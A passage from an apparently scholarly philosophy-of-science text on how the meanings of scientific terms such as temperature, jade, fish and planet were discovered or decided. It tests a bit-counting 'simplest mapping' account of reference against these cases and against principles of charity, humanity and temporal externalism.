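where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. Philosophers often quote "temperature is mean kinetic energy" as the standard example of a scientific identity. Norton objects that it holds only in special cases, and prefers the statistical definition, which rests on the factor $e^{-E/kT}$ for the probability of energy $E$.

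An equivalent definition for large systems uses entropy. If $g$ is the number of microscopic arrangements a system can have at energy $E$, its entropy is $S=k\ln g$, and its temperature is given by

$$\frac1T=\frac{dS}{dE}.$$

For a gas of $N$ single atoms, $g$ is proportional to $E^{3N/2}$. This gives $1/T=3Nk/2E$, so the energy per atom is $\tfrac32kT$, which matches the older formula. The result depends on how $g$ grows with energy, which differs in other systems. In copper at room temperature, for example, the electrons that carry current have an average kinetic energy about a hundred times $\tfrac32kT$, although they are at the same temperature as the rest of the metal.

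Radiation has a temperature but no molecules. The light inside a closed oven exchanges energy with the walls until the two reach equilibrium. If light of frequency $\nu$ can have energy only in multiples of $h\nu$, where $h$ is Planck's constant, the statistical definition gives each mode of vibration an average energy of

$$\frac{h\nu}{e^{h\nu/kT}-1}.$$

Max Planck reached this formula in 1900. Physicists now use it to assign a temperature of 2.7 kelvins to the radiation that fills space.

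Norsen quotes an 1892 encyclopaedia, which said that the phrase "temperature of space" is meaningless because only matter can have a true temperature. Its author knew that a thermometer in space would absorb radiation and give a reading, but did not count that reading as the temperature of the surrounding space. Anyone who defined temperature as mean kinetic energy would have to agree.

Regnault's word "temperature" is an awkward case for the simplest-mapping proposal. Suppose we translate it into the vocabulary of statistical physics, at 10 bits a word. "Mean kinetic energy" takes 30 bits and leaves hardly any exceptions that Regnault could have noticed. "Energy gained per unit of entropy" takes 60 bits. By the proposal's standard, the shorter mapping is better given the evidence available in the 1840s, but it is wrong about radiation and about the electrons in copper. If we allow the modern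 word "temperature" in the translation, that mapping takes only 10 bits, but we can't learn from it what either word refers to.

### Negative temperatures

Some atomic nuclei behave like small magnets. In a magnetic field, the simplest of them have just two states, which differ by an energy $\varepsilon$. If $N_1$ nuclei are in the lower state and $N_2$ are in the upper one, the statistical definition gives

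$$\frac{N_2}{N_1}=e^{-\varepsilon/kT},\qquad\text{so}\qquad T=\frac{\varepsilon}{k\ln(N_1/N_2)}.$$

$T$ is about $2.5\,\varepsilon/k$ when 60 per cent of the nuclei are in the lower state, and it grows without limit as the split approaches half and half. When 60 per cent are in the upper state, the logarithm is negative, so $T$ is about $-2.5\,\varepsilon/k$.

In 1951 Edward Purcell and Robert Pound produced such a state in a crystal of lithium fluoride by reversing the magnetic field too quickly for the nuclei to follow. Nuclei that had been in low-energy states were now in high-energy ones. The nuclei shared energy with one another much faster than with the rest of the crystal, so for some minutes they had a negative temperature while the rest of the crystal stayed at an ordinary one. A gas cannot have a negative temperature, because its molecules' kinetic energy has no upper limit.

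Nuclei at a negative temperature are hotter than any body at a positive temperature, not colder than absolute zero. When they lose energy, they become more evenly split between their energy levels, which allows more arrangements, so their entropy rises. A body at a positive temperature also gains entropy when it receives that energy. Because both gain entropy, heat flows from the nuclei to the body.

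Not all physicists accept negative temperatures, and the dispute is one of the main topics of a chapter on temperature in *Beyond Popular Science* (Silver, 2026). In 2014 Jörn Dunkel and Stefan Hilbert argued for calculating entropy from the number of arrangements with energy up to $E$, as Josiah Willard Gibbs had once suggested, instead of those with energy close to $E$. That number never falls as the energy rises, so the temperature is never negative. For an ordinary gas with $N$ atoms, the temperatures given by the two definitions differ by less than one part in $N$. This is a counterexample to Norton's view that no similar quantity lies close to temperature.

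Critics answered that on Gibbs's definition, two bodies at the same temperature may still exchange heat when they touch. The objection seems strong because scientists had relied on the rule that no heat flows between bodies at equal temperatures long before they had any theory of molecules.

### Discovery, choice and correction

Norsen thinks that all these extensions of the term were discoveries. On this view, people in the seventeenth century meant by "temperature" exactly what physicists mean by it when discussing the radiation in space or negative temperatures. The word applied to the same things all along, and scientists learned that more things had the property. He points out that each new definition kept the old one true and explained it. For example, the theory of molecules explains why a thermometer works, and the statistical definition explains why the formula for molecules holds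 in a gas.

Norsen also argues that the causal theory of reference fits this history badly. A causal theorist would have to say whether scientists discovered the real nature of temperature when they connected it with molecular motion or when they connected it with entropy.

Norsen's account works well for Wedgwood's kilns and for frozen mercury, where there was a right answer and people at first got it wrong. It is less convincing for Purcell and Pound's nuclei. A thermometer touching their crystal would have shown roughly room temperature, so he cannot simply say that the nuclei had the property thermometers had always measured.

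The philosopher Mark Wilson reads such cases differently. He argued in *Predicate Meets Property* (1982) that the early use of a word often does not determine which property it stands for. How people extend the word may depend on which new cases they meet first, as in his thought experiment about islanders who see an aircraft. In *Wandering Significance* (2006) he discussed "hardness", which engineers test by pressing a point into a metal and mineralogists test by scratching a stone. The two tests may rank some materials differently, and the ordinary use of "hard" does not make either test the correct one.

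Kelvin's first scale supports Wilson's reading. If physicists had kept it, the formula would have given Purcell and Pound's nuclei no temperature, because a negative number has no logarithm, and physicists might have said that the concept did not apply to them. They could also have adopted the scale $-1/T$, on which the nuclei would come after the hottest ordinary bodies. The nuclei are hotter whichever scale one uses, because heat flows from them to ordinary bodies. Calling their temperature negative was a choice, though a natural one for people who already used Kelvin's second scale.

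Chang is more interested in how scientists improved their standards. They first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what people felt, and then used thermometers to correct those feelings. Regnault's air thermometer replaced mercury, although he had used mercury thermometers to find the temperature of the air in its connecting tubes. (The tubes held so little air that any error was small.)

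Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier later corrected the air thermometer in the same way. They assumed that its readings were close to Kelvin's absolute temperature and used them to estimate how far real air departs from an ideal gas. They could then recalibrate the thermometer and, if necessary, repeat the calculation with the new readings. Chang thinks this is legitimate as long as each round improves on the last, even though each starts from a standard the scientists know is slightly wrong.

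Chang also denies that true temperature values existed before scientists could measure them successfully. This is plausible for the numbers, since Kelvin could have assigned different numbers to the same bodies. It is not plausible for the order of the temperatures, because copper needed a hotter furnace than silver to melt even before anybody could measure either melting point.

The definition of the kelvin changed again in 2019. Until then, the temperature at which water, ice and vapour exist together was defined as exactly 273.16 kelvins. The kelvin is now defined by a fixed value of Boltzmann's constant, so laboratories have to measure that temperature.

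## Jade, whales and Pluto: when a decision settles what a word covers

Physicists chose to call the temperature of Purcell and Pound's nuclei negative, but that choice didn't affect which way the heat flowed. Laporte argues that scientists make similar choices about words for kinds, such as "fish" and "water". People use a word for centuries without settling exactly what it covers. Then somebody finds something that fits the old usage in some ways but not in others, and experts decide whether to include it. Laporte thinks the opposite decision would often have been just as correct.

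On the usual causal theory, experts have nothing to decide, because the original samples had already settled the answer.

### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann wrote in 1945 that "most of our empirical concepts are not delimited in all possible directions", and called this open texture. In an example of his that Schloeder quotes, chemists find a substance that looks like gold and passes every chemical test for gold, but gives off a new sort of radiation. Waismann thought the existing meaning of "gold" would not settle whether to call it gold. "Mother" is a real example. The same woman used to produce the egg and carry the child. Now these can be different women, and it is pointless to ask which of them the old word really meant.

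A word with open texture may be clear in every case that has come up so far, and yet it may be unsettled whether the word applies in a new one. This differs from vagueness. "Bald" is vague because many men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald.

Schloeder objects that Laporte treats open texture as a hidden kind of vagueness and so underestimates the problem it poses. Laporte still accepts a causal theory of reference and thinks the theory only has to allow for some indeterminacy. Schloeder replies that it cannot allow for any here, because if the inner constitution of the samples fixes what "gold" covers, a new substance either has that constitution or lacks it.

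Schloeder's main example is the discovery of isotopes. In 1914 chemists found that lead from uranium ores had an atomic weight of about 206, compared with about 207 for ordinary lead, though no chemical process could separate the two. Chemists had used both atomic weight and chemical behaviour to identify an element. They now had to choose between these criteria, and they chose chemical behaviour, so they called both metals lead.

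Laporte doesn't think such choices threaten scientific progress. Scientists replace a statement that was neither clearly true nor clearly false with one that is clearly true, and they know more than before about both the old usage and the new. The philosopher John Dupré, who reviewed Laporte's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, illustrates this with "species". A species was once supposed to include all the relatives of its members. If all living things are related, that requirement implies that there is only one species and that no species has ever evolved into another. Biologists could have accepted this conclusion, but they dropped the requirement instead.

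### One word for two minerals

"Jade" covers two minerals. Nephrite is a silicate of calcium and magnesium, and jadeite is a silicate of sodium and aluminium. Both are tough, take a good polish and are often green. Putnam thought that Chinese speakers had always applied their word for jade to both. Laporte disagrees. According to Neil Levy's review of his book, he thinks that the Chinese had carved nephrite for thousands of years before they came across jadeite. The carvers knew nephrite so well that they saw at once that the new stone was different, but after some debate they called it jade too.

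If this is right, the Chinese were in much the same position as the visitor to Twin Earth in Putnam's thought experiment. Twin Earth is an imaginary planet where the liquid in the lakes looks and behaves like water but has a different composition. Putnam argued that our word "water" does not cover that liquid. The Chinese gave the opposite answer about jade, and Laporte thinks neither answer is a mistake.

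The European word, however, was first used for a stone from Mesoamerica, not China. Hughes, in *Chinese Jade • Guangzhou Jade Market Puzzle*, follows a 2007 history of the word by the philosopher Ian Hacking. In the sixteenth century the Spanish came across a green stone, now called jadeite, that people treasured throughout Mesoamerica. The Spanish believed it cured pains in the side and named it *piedra de ijada*, or "stone of the flank". *Broken Bangle* (Liu, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) reprints evidence that the French called it *l'éjade* in the 1630s and later miswrote this as *le jade*.

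By the middle of the seventeenth century the American supply had disappeared. According to the American Museum of Natural History's *"Jade" By Any Other Name*, Europeans forgot the stone but remembered its name, and applied it to carvings arriving from China. The traditional Chinese carving stone was nephrite, so the European word passed from jadeite to nephrite, apparently without anyone deciding that it should. A causal theorist who went only by the original samples would have to say that Europeans were wrong to call nephrite jade.

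Laporte's account of the Chinese decision is also doubtful. Liu and colleagues say that the Chinese word *yù* covers agate, turquoise, lapis lazuli and many other carving stones as well as nephrite and jadeite. They campaign in their book to replace "jadeite" with the Chinese name *fei cui*, and jade dealers helped to pay for the book, but their claim about *yù* has some independent support. Hughes mentions that archaeologists found ornaments of Dushan jade, which is neither nephrite nor jadeite, in Shang kings' tombs that are more than 3,000 years old. If *yù* was always this broad, then calling jadeite *yù* settled nothing that earlier usage had left open.

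The French had more of a decision to make. In 1863 the chemist Alexis Damour analysed some bright green carvings that had reached Paris after British and French troops looted the Summer Palace near Beijing. People already called the material "green jade". Damour found that it differed chemically from the white jade he had analysed in the 1840s, and named it "jadeite". The French could then have kept "jade" for the white stone alone, but they went on using it for both. McDowell points out in *Externalism without Essentialism* that Kripke had considered such a case. Kripke thought that if the first samples of gold had been roughly half one substance and half another, we might have said that there were two kinds of gold or dropped the word.

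The way the green stone arrived may have influenced the choice. In *Tolerance, Flexibility and the Application of Kind Terms*, Martí and Ramirez-Ludeña retell Mark Wilson's story of islanders who know of no flying things except birds. If the islanders first see an aeroplane in the air, they call it a bird and conclude that some birds are not alive. If they first see one on the ground, they say it is not a bird and conclude that things other than birds can fly. Either way, they think they are using the word as they always have. The Parisians first saw the green stone as carvings from a Chinese palace, a form in which they might have expected to see jade.

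The simplest mapping gives too definite an answer about "jade". Suppose that a Paris dealer in 1850 has 64 carvings labelled "jade", all of them nephrite. At the usual 10 bits a word, mapping "jade" to "nephrite" takes 10 bits and mapping it to "nephrite or jadeite" takes 30. Suppose that by 1862, four of the 64 carvings are jadeite. Each exception takes 6 bits to pick out and 10 to name, so mapping "jade" to "nephrite" now takes 74 bits, while the longer phrase still takes 30. The proposal therefore implies that the word changed its meaning between 1850 and 1862, before anyone in Paris knew that there were two minerals. If we also allow a mapping to the modern word "jade", which covers both minerals and takes 10 bits, the result for 1850 is a tie, which is better because the dealer had never had to decide whether "jade" covered jadeite.

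### Objections to the jade example

Levy asks how much the difference between the two minerals matters to Chinese speakers. If they distinguish the minerals when the difference matters, then calling both "jade" may be no more significant than calling koalas "bears", which few people would take as evidence that "bear" has open texture.

Until the 1860s "jade" had all the features of a word for a natural kind, yet it now applies to two chemically different kinds. Longy (2018), in *Do we need two notions of natural kind*, argues that Laporte's appeal to open texture does not explain this. By the standards philosophers normally use, today's "jade" still names a natural kind, so she distinguishes scientific kinds from common ones. Common kinds are more than arbitrary collections, because we can use them to explain and predict things. Both sorts of jade, for example, are masses of tightly interlocking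 crystals, so a carver can expect either to survive being cut very thin. If Longy is right, "jade" may already have named a common kind that included both stones, and the French may not have been filling a gap in the word's meaning when they kept it for both.

Putnam might have accepted much of this. Hacking (2007), in *Putnam's Theory of Natural Kinds and Their Names*, stresses that for Putnam, two samples are the same stuff if they share important properties, and which properties are important depends on our interests. So a chemist and a carver can give different answers about jade without either being wrong.

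Laporte also compares "topaz" with "ruby". "Topaz" at first applied only to a yellow stone, and people extended it to blue stones after finding that they had basically the same structure. Rubies and blue sapphires are both corundum, so they also have basically the same structure, but nobody calls a sapphire a blue ruby. So stones with the same structure don't always share a name, and if Laporte is right about jade, stones that share a name don't always have the same structure.

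"Ruby" is a less clear case of choice, because it may always have meant a red stone. But it was still an open question which red stones the word covered. Until the late eighteenth century jewellers also called red spinels rubies, including the "Black Prince's Ruby" in the British crown. When mineralogists showed that spinel was a different mineral, it lost the name despite its colour. Jewellers could instead have said that there were two kinds of ruby, as they did with jade.

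### Whether anyone discovered that whales are not fish

"Whales are mammals, not fish" combines two claims with different histories. The Swedish naturalist Carl Linnaeus put whales among the fishes in the first edition of his *Systema Naturae* (1735). In the tenth edition (1758), he introduced the class Mammalia, named after the breasts with which its females suckle their young, and put whales in it. The word "mammal" therefore covered whales from the start. People had to discover that whales suckle their young, but once they knew that, they needed no further discovery to call whales mammals.

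"Fish" is much older, and people used it more loosely. Samuel Johnson's dictionary of 1755 defined a fish as an animal that inhabits the water, and we still say "shellfish" and "starfish". Aristotle already knew that whales and dolphins breathe air and suckle their young, and whalers had cut up thousands of them. So no new fact seems to have changed people's minds, as one should have if zoologists had discovered that whales were not fish in this old sense. The narrator of Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick* (1851) lists Linnaeus's reasons for separating whales from fish but still calls the whale a fish.

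In December 1818 a New York jury had to decide whether whale oil was fish oil. State law required fish oil to be inspected, and an inspector named James Maurice sued Samuel Judd, a merchant who had bought three casks of whale oil without having them inspected. Samuel Mitchill, the city's best-known naturalist, testified that whales are not fish. A juror could accept what he said about lungs and warm blood and still disagree with him about what the word "fish" covered. The jury took about fifteen minutes to decide for Maurice. Soon afterwards the legislature exempted whale oil from the law.

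The verdict is weak evidence of what "fish" meant in ordinary English, because the jury was interpreting a law, and dealers had testified that they traded "fish oil" and "whale oil" as different goods. But the trial shows that people who knew the relevant facts and spoke the language fluently could disagree about whether a whale was a fish, as we should expect if Laporte is right that the old usage left the question open. Dupré also thinks experts decided the matter and then persuaded the public, which they never tried to do with jade.

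Martí and Ramirez-Ludeña suggest that the decision feels like a discovery because, once one use of a word is established, we tend to look back as if it had always been the only correct one.

Later biology gives less support than one might expect to the decision that whales are not fish, because ancestry does not by itself exclude them. Many biologists want the groups they name to be complete branches of the tree of life, each consisting of an ancestor and all its descendants. A lungfish is more closely related to a whale than to a trout, because whales descend from land animals that came from the lungfish's side of the tree. The smallest complete branch that contains all fishes therefore also contains whales, along with cows and people. Biologists who want "fish" to name a complete branch must accept that whales are fish. Most biologists instead accept that "fish" does not name a complete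 branch, and use the word informally for animals such as sharks and trout.

### Nine planets, eight or more than a hundred

When Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto in 1930, astronomers thought it might be about as massive as the Earth. In 1978 they discovered its moon Charon, whose orbit showed that Pluto had only about a five-hundredth of the Earth's mass. From 1992 they found many other icy bodies beyond Neptune, and in 2005 they announced one, later named Eris, that seemed slightly larger than Pluto. They then had to call Eris the tenth planet or explain why Pluto was a planet and Eris was not.

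The International Astronomical Union, which sets official names in astronomy, took up the question at its General Assembly in Prague in August 2006. An early draft would have made any round body that orbits the sun a planet unless it was a moon, which gave twelve planets, including Eris, Charon (which the draft did not count as a moon) and the asteroid Ceres. After a week of argument, members adopted a stricter definition. A planet is a body that

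1. orbits the sun,
2. has enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and
3. has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit.

Pluto fails the third condition. The members put it in a new category, "dwarf planet", for bodies that meet the other two conditions and are not moons. They rejected an amendment that would have called the eight larger bodies "classical planets" and counted dwarf planets as planets too. They voted by raising cards on the last day of the meeting, when about 420 members remained, fewer than 5 per cent of the total.

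When mappings are compared, the definition and the amendment account for earlier usage almost equally well. Suppose a textbook from 1990 lists 64 bodies in the solar system and says that nine are planets. If its "planet" meant what the union adopted, the book was wrong about Pluto. If it meant what the amendment proposed, the book was right about Pluto but wrong to leave out Ceres. Either mapping needs one exception, and picking out one body from 64 takes 6 bits.

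As with "mass", the total length depends on the vocabulary, and in this case the vote settled the vocabulary. In today's vocabulary, mapping the old word to "planet" takes 16 bits and mapping it to "planet or dwarf planet" takes 46. If the amendment had passed, "planet" would cover dwarf planets and still take 16 bits, while "classical planet" would take 26. Whichever side won, the simplest mapping would have implied that people had always used the word with the winning side's meaning.

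### Orbits and geology

Many planetary scientists objected at once, and about 300 signed a petition saying that they would not use the definition. One complaint was that no planet has literally cleared its neighbourhood. Thousands of asteroids cross or come near the earth's orbit, and thousands more share Jupiter's. Defenders answer that a planet only has to dominate its region, as Jupiter's gravity controls the asteroids that share its orbit. In 2015 the astronomer Jean-Luc Margot made this precise with a formula for whether a body could clear its orbit within its star's lifetime. For bodies that orbit the sun, it is

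$$\Pi = \frac{807\,m}{a^{9/8}},$$

where $m$ is the body's mass and $a$ its distance from the sun, both relative to the earth's. A body can clear its orbit if Π is at least 1. The earth scores 807, Neptune about 300 and Mars 54, the lowest of the eight planets. Ceres scores 0.04 and Pluto 0.03. Nothing known in the solar system falls between Mars and Ceres, a gap of more than a thousandfold. Norton's sparse spaces have gaps like this, and it means that the line between planets and other bodies does not depend on exactly where one sets the threshold.

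Critics dislike that, under this definition, the same body could be a planet in one place and not in another. By the formula, the earth would score 13 at Pluto's distance and still be a planet, but Mercury would score 0.7 and would not. A geologist who studies volcanoes or mountains has little use for this distinction.

In 2017 Kirby Runyon, Alan Stern and others proposed a geophysical definition instead. Under it, a planet is any body that is massive enough to be round and has never sustained nuclear fusion, whatever it orbits. Pluto, our moon and more than a hundred other known bodies would then be planets. The New Horizons spacecraft, whose mission Stern led, had flown past Pluto in 2015. It found flowing glaciers of nitrogen ice and mountains of water ice, features that give Pluto more in common geologically with Mars than with a small asteroid.

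Roundness gives a less clear boundary. Saturn's moon Mimas is round, but Neptune's moon Proteus is lumpy even though it is slightly larger. The geophysical definition also departs further from recent usage. Under that definition, the 1990 textbook would be wrong about Ceres and about 19 round moons, and correcting these errors would take about 120 bits.

Supporters of the geophysical definition reply that older usage matters too. Galileo called the moons of Jupiter planets, and Philip Metzger and colleagues argued in 2022 that scientists kept calling moons planets until the early twentieth century. The history of Ceres is also disputed. Astronomers counted it as a planet after its discovery in 1801, and the usual account is that they stopped when they found many other bodies in similar orbits. That would be a good precedent for reclassifying Pluto. But Metzger and colleagues argued in 2019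 that scientists kept calling asteroids planets until the 1950s, and stopped because they had learned that asteroids differ geologically from planets.

The 2006 definition is still in force in 2026. Its most obvious defect is that it covers only bodies that orbit the sun, while astronomers have found more than 6,000 planets around other stars. In 2024 Margot, Brett Gladman and Tony Yang proposed a definition that includes these planets and replaces the requirements that a planet be round and have cleared its orbit with a minimum mass of $10^{23}$ kilograms. Mercury has about three times that mass and Pluto about an eighth of it, so Pluto would still not be a planet. The union did not vote on the proposal at its General Assembly that year, and the next assembly is due in 2027. Many planetary scientists still call Pluto a planet, and in 2024 Arizona, where Tombaugh discovered it, made it the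 official state planet.

### What could have been a mistake

Even where usage left a question open, it had usually settled a good deal else.

| Word | Already settled | Left open | What influenced the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jade, in France before 1863 | Nephrite carvings count and glass copies do not | A second mineral that looks and carves much the same | Trade and the habit of calling it "green jade" |
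| Ruby, around 1700 | A ruby is a red gemstone | Red stones of another mineral | Chemical structure |
| Fish, around 1750 | Herring count and cows do not | Whales | Anatomy and the usefulness of Linnaeus's classes |
| Planet, around 2000 | Mars and Jupiter count and stars do not | Small round bodies in crowded orbits | The gap in Π and the habit of listing only a few planets |

At a Guangzhou market, Hughes and his colleagues bought some white pebbles that looked like nephrite. Laboratory tests showed that several were glass. The team called the glass pebbles imitations, and it would have been absurd to call them a third kind of jade.

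Martí and Ramirez-Ludeña mention non-scientific influences on such decisions, including money, politics and social pressure, and discuss whether the Olympic authorities will count video games as sports. But they think some words leave no room for choice. "Tungsten", for example, applies only to the element with atomic number 74.

A realist can accept that scientists have choices and still hold that many possible answers would have been wrong. Levy reports that Laporte himself agrees that biologists could have said that whales are fish, but not that they are rodents or primates. *Two approaches to natural kinds* (Crane 2021) describes a common view among philosophers of science that a good classification has to fit real causes but also depends on what one wants to explain. "Newtonian fluid", for example, covers liquids and gases of very different composition because they flow according to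 the same laws. On this view, there can be several good ways to classify planets, though there are many more bad ones.

Massimi (2012), in *Dwatery ocean*, argues that even some of Laporte's own options were not equally good. Heavy water contains deuterium, a heavier isotope of hydrogen, and Laporte holds that chemists could have decided it was not water. Massimi replies that only about 150 in every million hydrogen atoms in natural water are deuterium, so people on Earth had no natural sample of heavy water to name as a separate substance. She also argues that using "water" in a way that excluded heavy water would be less useful for predicting how new samples will behave.

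Massimi cites a similar objection by Robin Hendry, which bears on the isotopes of lead. If chemists had sorted elements by atomic weight, they would have grouped some argon atoms with some potassium atoms, since both can have a weight of 40. Argon reacts with almost nothing, whereas potassium catches fire in water. Chemists did have to choose, but sorting by weight would have been a bad choice for explaining chemical reactions.

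Massimi allows that Laporte has a better case in biology, because rival schools of biologists classify species and larger groups differently. The same is true of planets, since people who study orbits and people who study geology each classify them in a way that suits their own purposes.

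## Judging earlier speakers by later theories

A historian who asks what a Paris dealer meant by "jade" in 1850 knows that the word is used for two different minerals, which the dealer did not know. This knowledge helps the historian notice the dealer's mistakes, but it may also tempt the historian to choose whatever meaning makes the dealer right by today's standards. Philosophers have proposed several rules for interpreting other people, which differ in how the interpreter should use present knowledge.

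### Charity and humanity

The best-known rule is the principle of charity, which says roughly that a good interpretation makes a speaker mostly right. *A New Approach to Charity* traces it to the philosopher Neil Wilson's 1959 article about reference. Wilson advised translators to take a name to stand for whichever individual makes the largest number of the speaker's statements true. W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson later applied charity to whole languages.

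Richard Grandy proposed the principle of humanity in 1973. Under this principle, we should assume that a speaker's beliefs and desires are connected to one another and to the world much as ours are. We should attribute to the speaker the attitudes that "one supposes one would have oneself in those circumstances", as Daniel Dennett put it (quoted in MDWiki's *Principle of humanity*). Kitcher relied on this principle when he looked for the best explanation of what Priestley said.

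In Grandy's example, Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." Paul can see a man with a martini glass, but the glass contains water and the man is not a philosopher. The only man drinking a martini is a philosopher who is out of sight in the garden. Under the principle of charity, Paul is referring to the man in the garden, because the sentence is true of him. Under the principle of humanity, Paul is referring to the man with the water, because Paul has never seen the other man and anybody in his place could have made the same mistakes.

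The principle of humanity surely gives the right interpretation of Paul. But *Charity and Humanity in the Philosophy of Language* (2008) argues that Grandy's criticism works only against Quine's version of charity. According to notes from Lander University, Davidson also wanted interpreters to assume that a speaker is responding to whatever they themselves would respond to in similar circumstances. His version of charity would therefore also pick the man with the water.

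The two rules also give different results for Wedgwood's furnace readings. If "degrees of heat" meant how much the clay had shrunk, nearly all his readings were correct, so simple charity favours that meaning. The humanity rule favours temperature, because he was trying to extend Fahrenheit's scale and had no better way to check his results.

Choosing the simplest mapping is a form of charity, because each false belief that a mapping attributes to a speaker makes the mapping more complex. To follow the principle of humanity instead, we could add fewer bits for mistakes that were easy to make. Suppose half of all guests would mistake water in a martini glass for a martini, and a quarter would wrongly take the man holding it for a philosopher. These mistakes then add 1 bit and 2 bits. If only one new arrival in a thousand would talk about a man he had never seen, interpreting Paul as talking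 about the man in the garden adds about 10 bits. The man with the water is now the simpler choice by about 7 bits. Such probabilities would be much harder to estimate for Dalton or Priestley.

### Counting the same sentences twice

The test compares the simplest mapping with independent evidence of what speakers meant. If we use present theory to interpret that evidence charitably, it is no longer independent. For example, a charitable historian will conclude that a chemist in 1890 used "atom" for what we call atoms, because this reading makes the chemist's table of atomic weights correct. The simplest mapping gives the same answer because that reading leaves few exceptions. But the exceptions are the sentences the historian would count as false. Since both methods count the same mistakes, their agreement provides very little evidence of what the chemist meant.

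The agreement between the two methods follows only partly from how they are defined, because charity does not depend on the length of the rule. In the star catalogue, charity would select the 70-bit mapping, which makes every entry correct, over the 34-bit mapping, which leaves three exceptions. The two methods are most likely to agree when a short rule is also very accurate, so easy cases such as "atom" support the proposal less than they seem to.

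Stanford similarly complains that a realist can choose Psillos's core descriptions "with one eye on current theories' claims about nature". One of his examples is August Weismann, who argued in 1892 that the hereditary material, or germ-plasm, is in the nuclei of cells. Weismann also thought different cells of the body must receive different parts of it, because he could see no other way for them to become different. He called this conclusion inevitable. Biologists now think nearly all the cells in a body have the same genes and differ in which ones are active.

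A historian who knows this will probably leave Weismann's claim about different parts out of the core description and conclude that "germ-plasm" referred to the genetic material in chromosomes. Someone who had asked Weismann in 1892 what the germ-plasm had to be like would have included the claim. If the modern conclusion still seems right, that is because biologists already had a sample of the material in the nucleus, which they could stain and watch under a microscope. We can know they had this sample without relying on modern genetics.

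### Letting later speakers decide

Some philosophers, called temporal externalists, hold that how people later use a word helps to fix what it meant before. They therefore don't think it is a mistake to let later usage influence how we interpret earlier speakers.

Their standard example is Mark Wilson's islanders, who call an aeroplane a bird if they first see one flying but not if they first see one on the ground. In Iikawa and Sasaki's version, the islanders would call a crashed plane a house. Wilson thought that before any plane arrived, nothing settled whether their word for birds applied to planes. He held that an interpreter should rely only on reasonable extrapolations from a community's practice at the time.

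In *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, Jackman (1999) draws a different conclusion from the story. Jackman thinks islanders who first see a plane in the air would be right to say they had always meant flying things, and that those who first see one on the ground would be right to say they had always meant birds.

Jackman also gives a real example. Around 1820, naturalists introduced the name "Grant's zebra" for a zebra found in Kenya, and a few years later they named another, from what is now Zimbabwe, "Chapman's zebra". They then discovered that the two interbreed near the Zambezi river and gradually merge into each other. If they had explored the Zambezi first, they would probably have used "Grant's zebra" for the whole species. The Kenyan zebras have striped feet, unlike those in Zimbabwe. On Jackman's view, someone who said in 1820 that Grant's zebra has striped feet was right,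 but would have been wrong if later naturalists had explored the Zambezi first.

Jackman denies that this makes the future cause changes in the past. He points out that if a man buys a lottery ticket and his number comes up five days later, we can say that he bought the winning ticket, though the draw had no effect on the purchase. He also holds that later speakers can choose only among meanings that fit the earlier usage about equally well. "Girl" once applied to children of both sexes, and the people who used it for boys did not become wrong when the word narrowed. If a community splits and its two halves choose different meanings, neither half can say what their predecessors meant.

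Gary Ebbs objects that future speakers can be mistaken too, and that however long people use a word, they could always extend it in more than one way. Jackman (2020), in *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use*, answers the first objection by suggesting that a word means whatever makes the largest share of its past, present and future uses true. This applies Neil Wilson's principle of charity to more speakers, so it doesn't remove the circularity.

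*Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future* argues that the islanders can have meant the same thing only if they already had some belief that made room for aeroplanes, and that temporal externalists haven't explained how they could. Jussi Haukioja, in a passage the paper quotes, requires only that speakers be disposed to re-evaluate their earlier use of a word when they learn how others came to use it. People who let experts decide what counts as a planet seem to have this disposition, but it is doubtful that a whaler who is sure he knows what a fish is has it too.

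Under temporal externalism, one failure of the simplest mapping would not count as a failure. The mapping would have given the old word "planet" the meaning favored by whichever side won the astronomers' vote on Pluto, and a temporal externalist may think this is correct. But the proposal would then pass the test too easily, because the vote would determine both the mapping and the answer it had to match. Jackman's own rule about splits may also apply, since many planetary scientists never accepted the definition that won.

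Later usage can only decide between readings that fit earlier usage equally well. Suppose chemists had kept "phlogiston" as their word for chemical energy, as Crum Brown's remark of 1864 might have encouraged them to do. For Jackman, this would show that Priestley had meant energy only if that reading already fitted the usage of Priestley's time as well as any other. We would still need eighteenth-century evidence to find out whether it did.

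### Reference by operations

Historians call accounts "Whig history" when they treat the past as progress towards the present and judge people by how much they contributed to it. In *How and How Not to Be Whiggish About 'Phlogiston'*, Hricko (2016) applies this idea to reference. He thinks it would be Whiggish to say that "phlogiston" sometimes referred to free electrons, but not to say that it sometimes referred to hydrogen. On his theory, a scientific term refers through the operations scientists use to identify what they are talking about. Cavendish could make and collect inflammable air (hydrogen), but nobody in his day had a procedure for identifying free electrons.

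The chemists themselves also identified phlogiston with hydrogen. Hricko (2017), in *Scientific Rationality*, says that several prominent supporters of phlogiston did so in the late eighteenth century and that the identification was fairly well established by the early nineteenth. Kim (2008), in *The 'Instrumental' Reality of Phlogiston*, argues that for French chemists phlogiston was as real as any other substance, partly because they obtained it through operations on materials. Lavoisier, by contrast, called it imaginary.

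A historian can describe an operation without knowing any later chemistry, and a shared operation explains how chemists could use several names for one gas interchangeably. But Kirwan gave up phlogiston while he could still make as much inflammable air as he liked, so he must have meant more by "phlogiston" than the operation.

It can also be hard to tell whether two operations identify the same thing. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1927 that, strictly speaking, different ways of measuring define different concepts. On this view Thomson, who bent cathode rays, and Zeeman, who measured spectral lines, had two concepts of the electron. Lorentz's theory of 1896 already connected their measurements, so we don't need a later theory to connect them. We do need one for "phlogisticated air", because the chemists who prepared it did not know that it contained argon as well as nitrogen.

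### From reference to existence

Bishop and Stich (1998) argue in *The Flight to Reference* that even if we could settle what an old word referred to, we would need a further premise to draw any conclusion about what exists.

Some philosophers argue that there are no beliefs, because our everyday theory of the mind is badly wrong and the main terms of a badly wrong theory refer to nothing. William Lycan accepts that the everyday theory may be badly wrong, but he prefers a causal theory of reference. He expects "belief" to refer to some inner state that we don't yet understand well, so he concludes that there are beliefs. The two sides could agree about everything in the brain and still disagree about whether there are beliefs, because they hold different theories of reference.

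Both arguments need the premise that something is a belief if and only if the word "belief" refers to it. Each side has to defend this premise, even though it seems obvious. If every correct account of reference has to make it true, each side must show that its own account does. The word refers to different things on the two accounts, so at most one of them can make the premise true. If a correct account need not make it true, each side needs some other reason to accept it. Bishop and Stich know of nobody who has offered either kind of argument.

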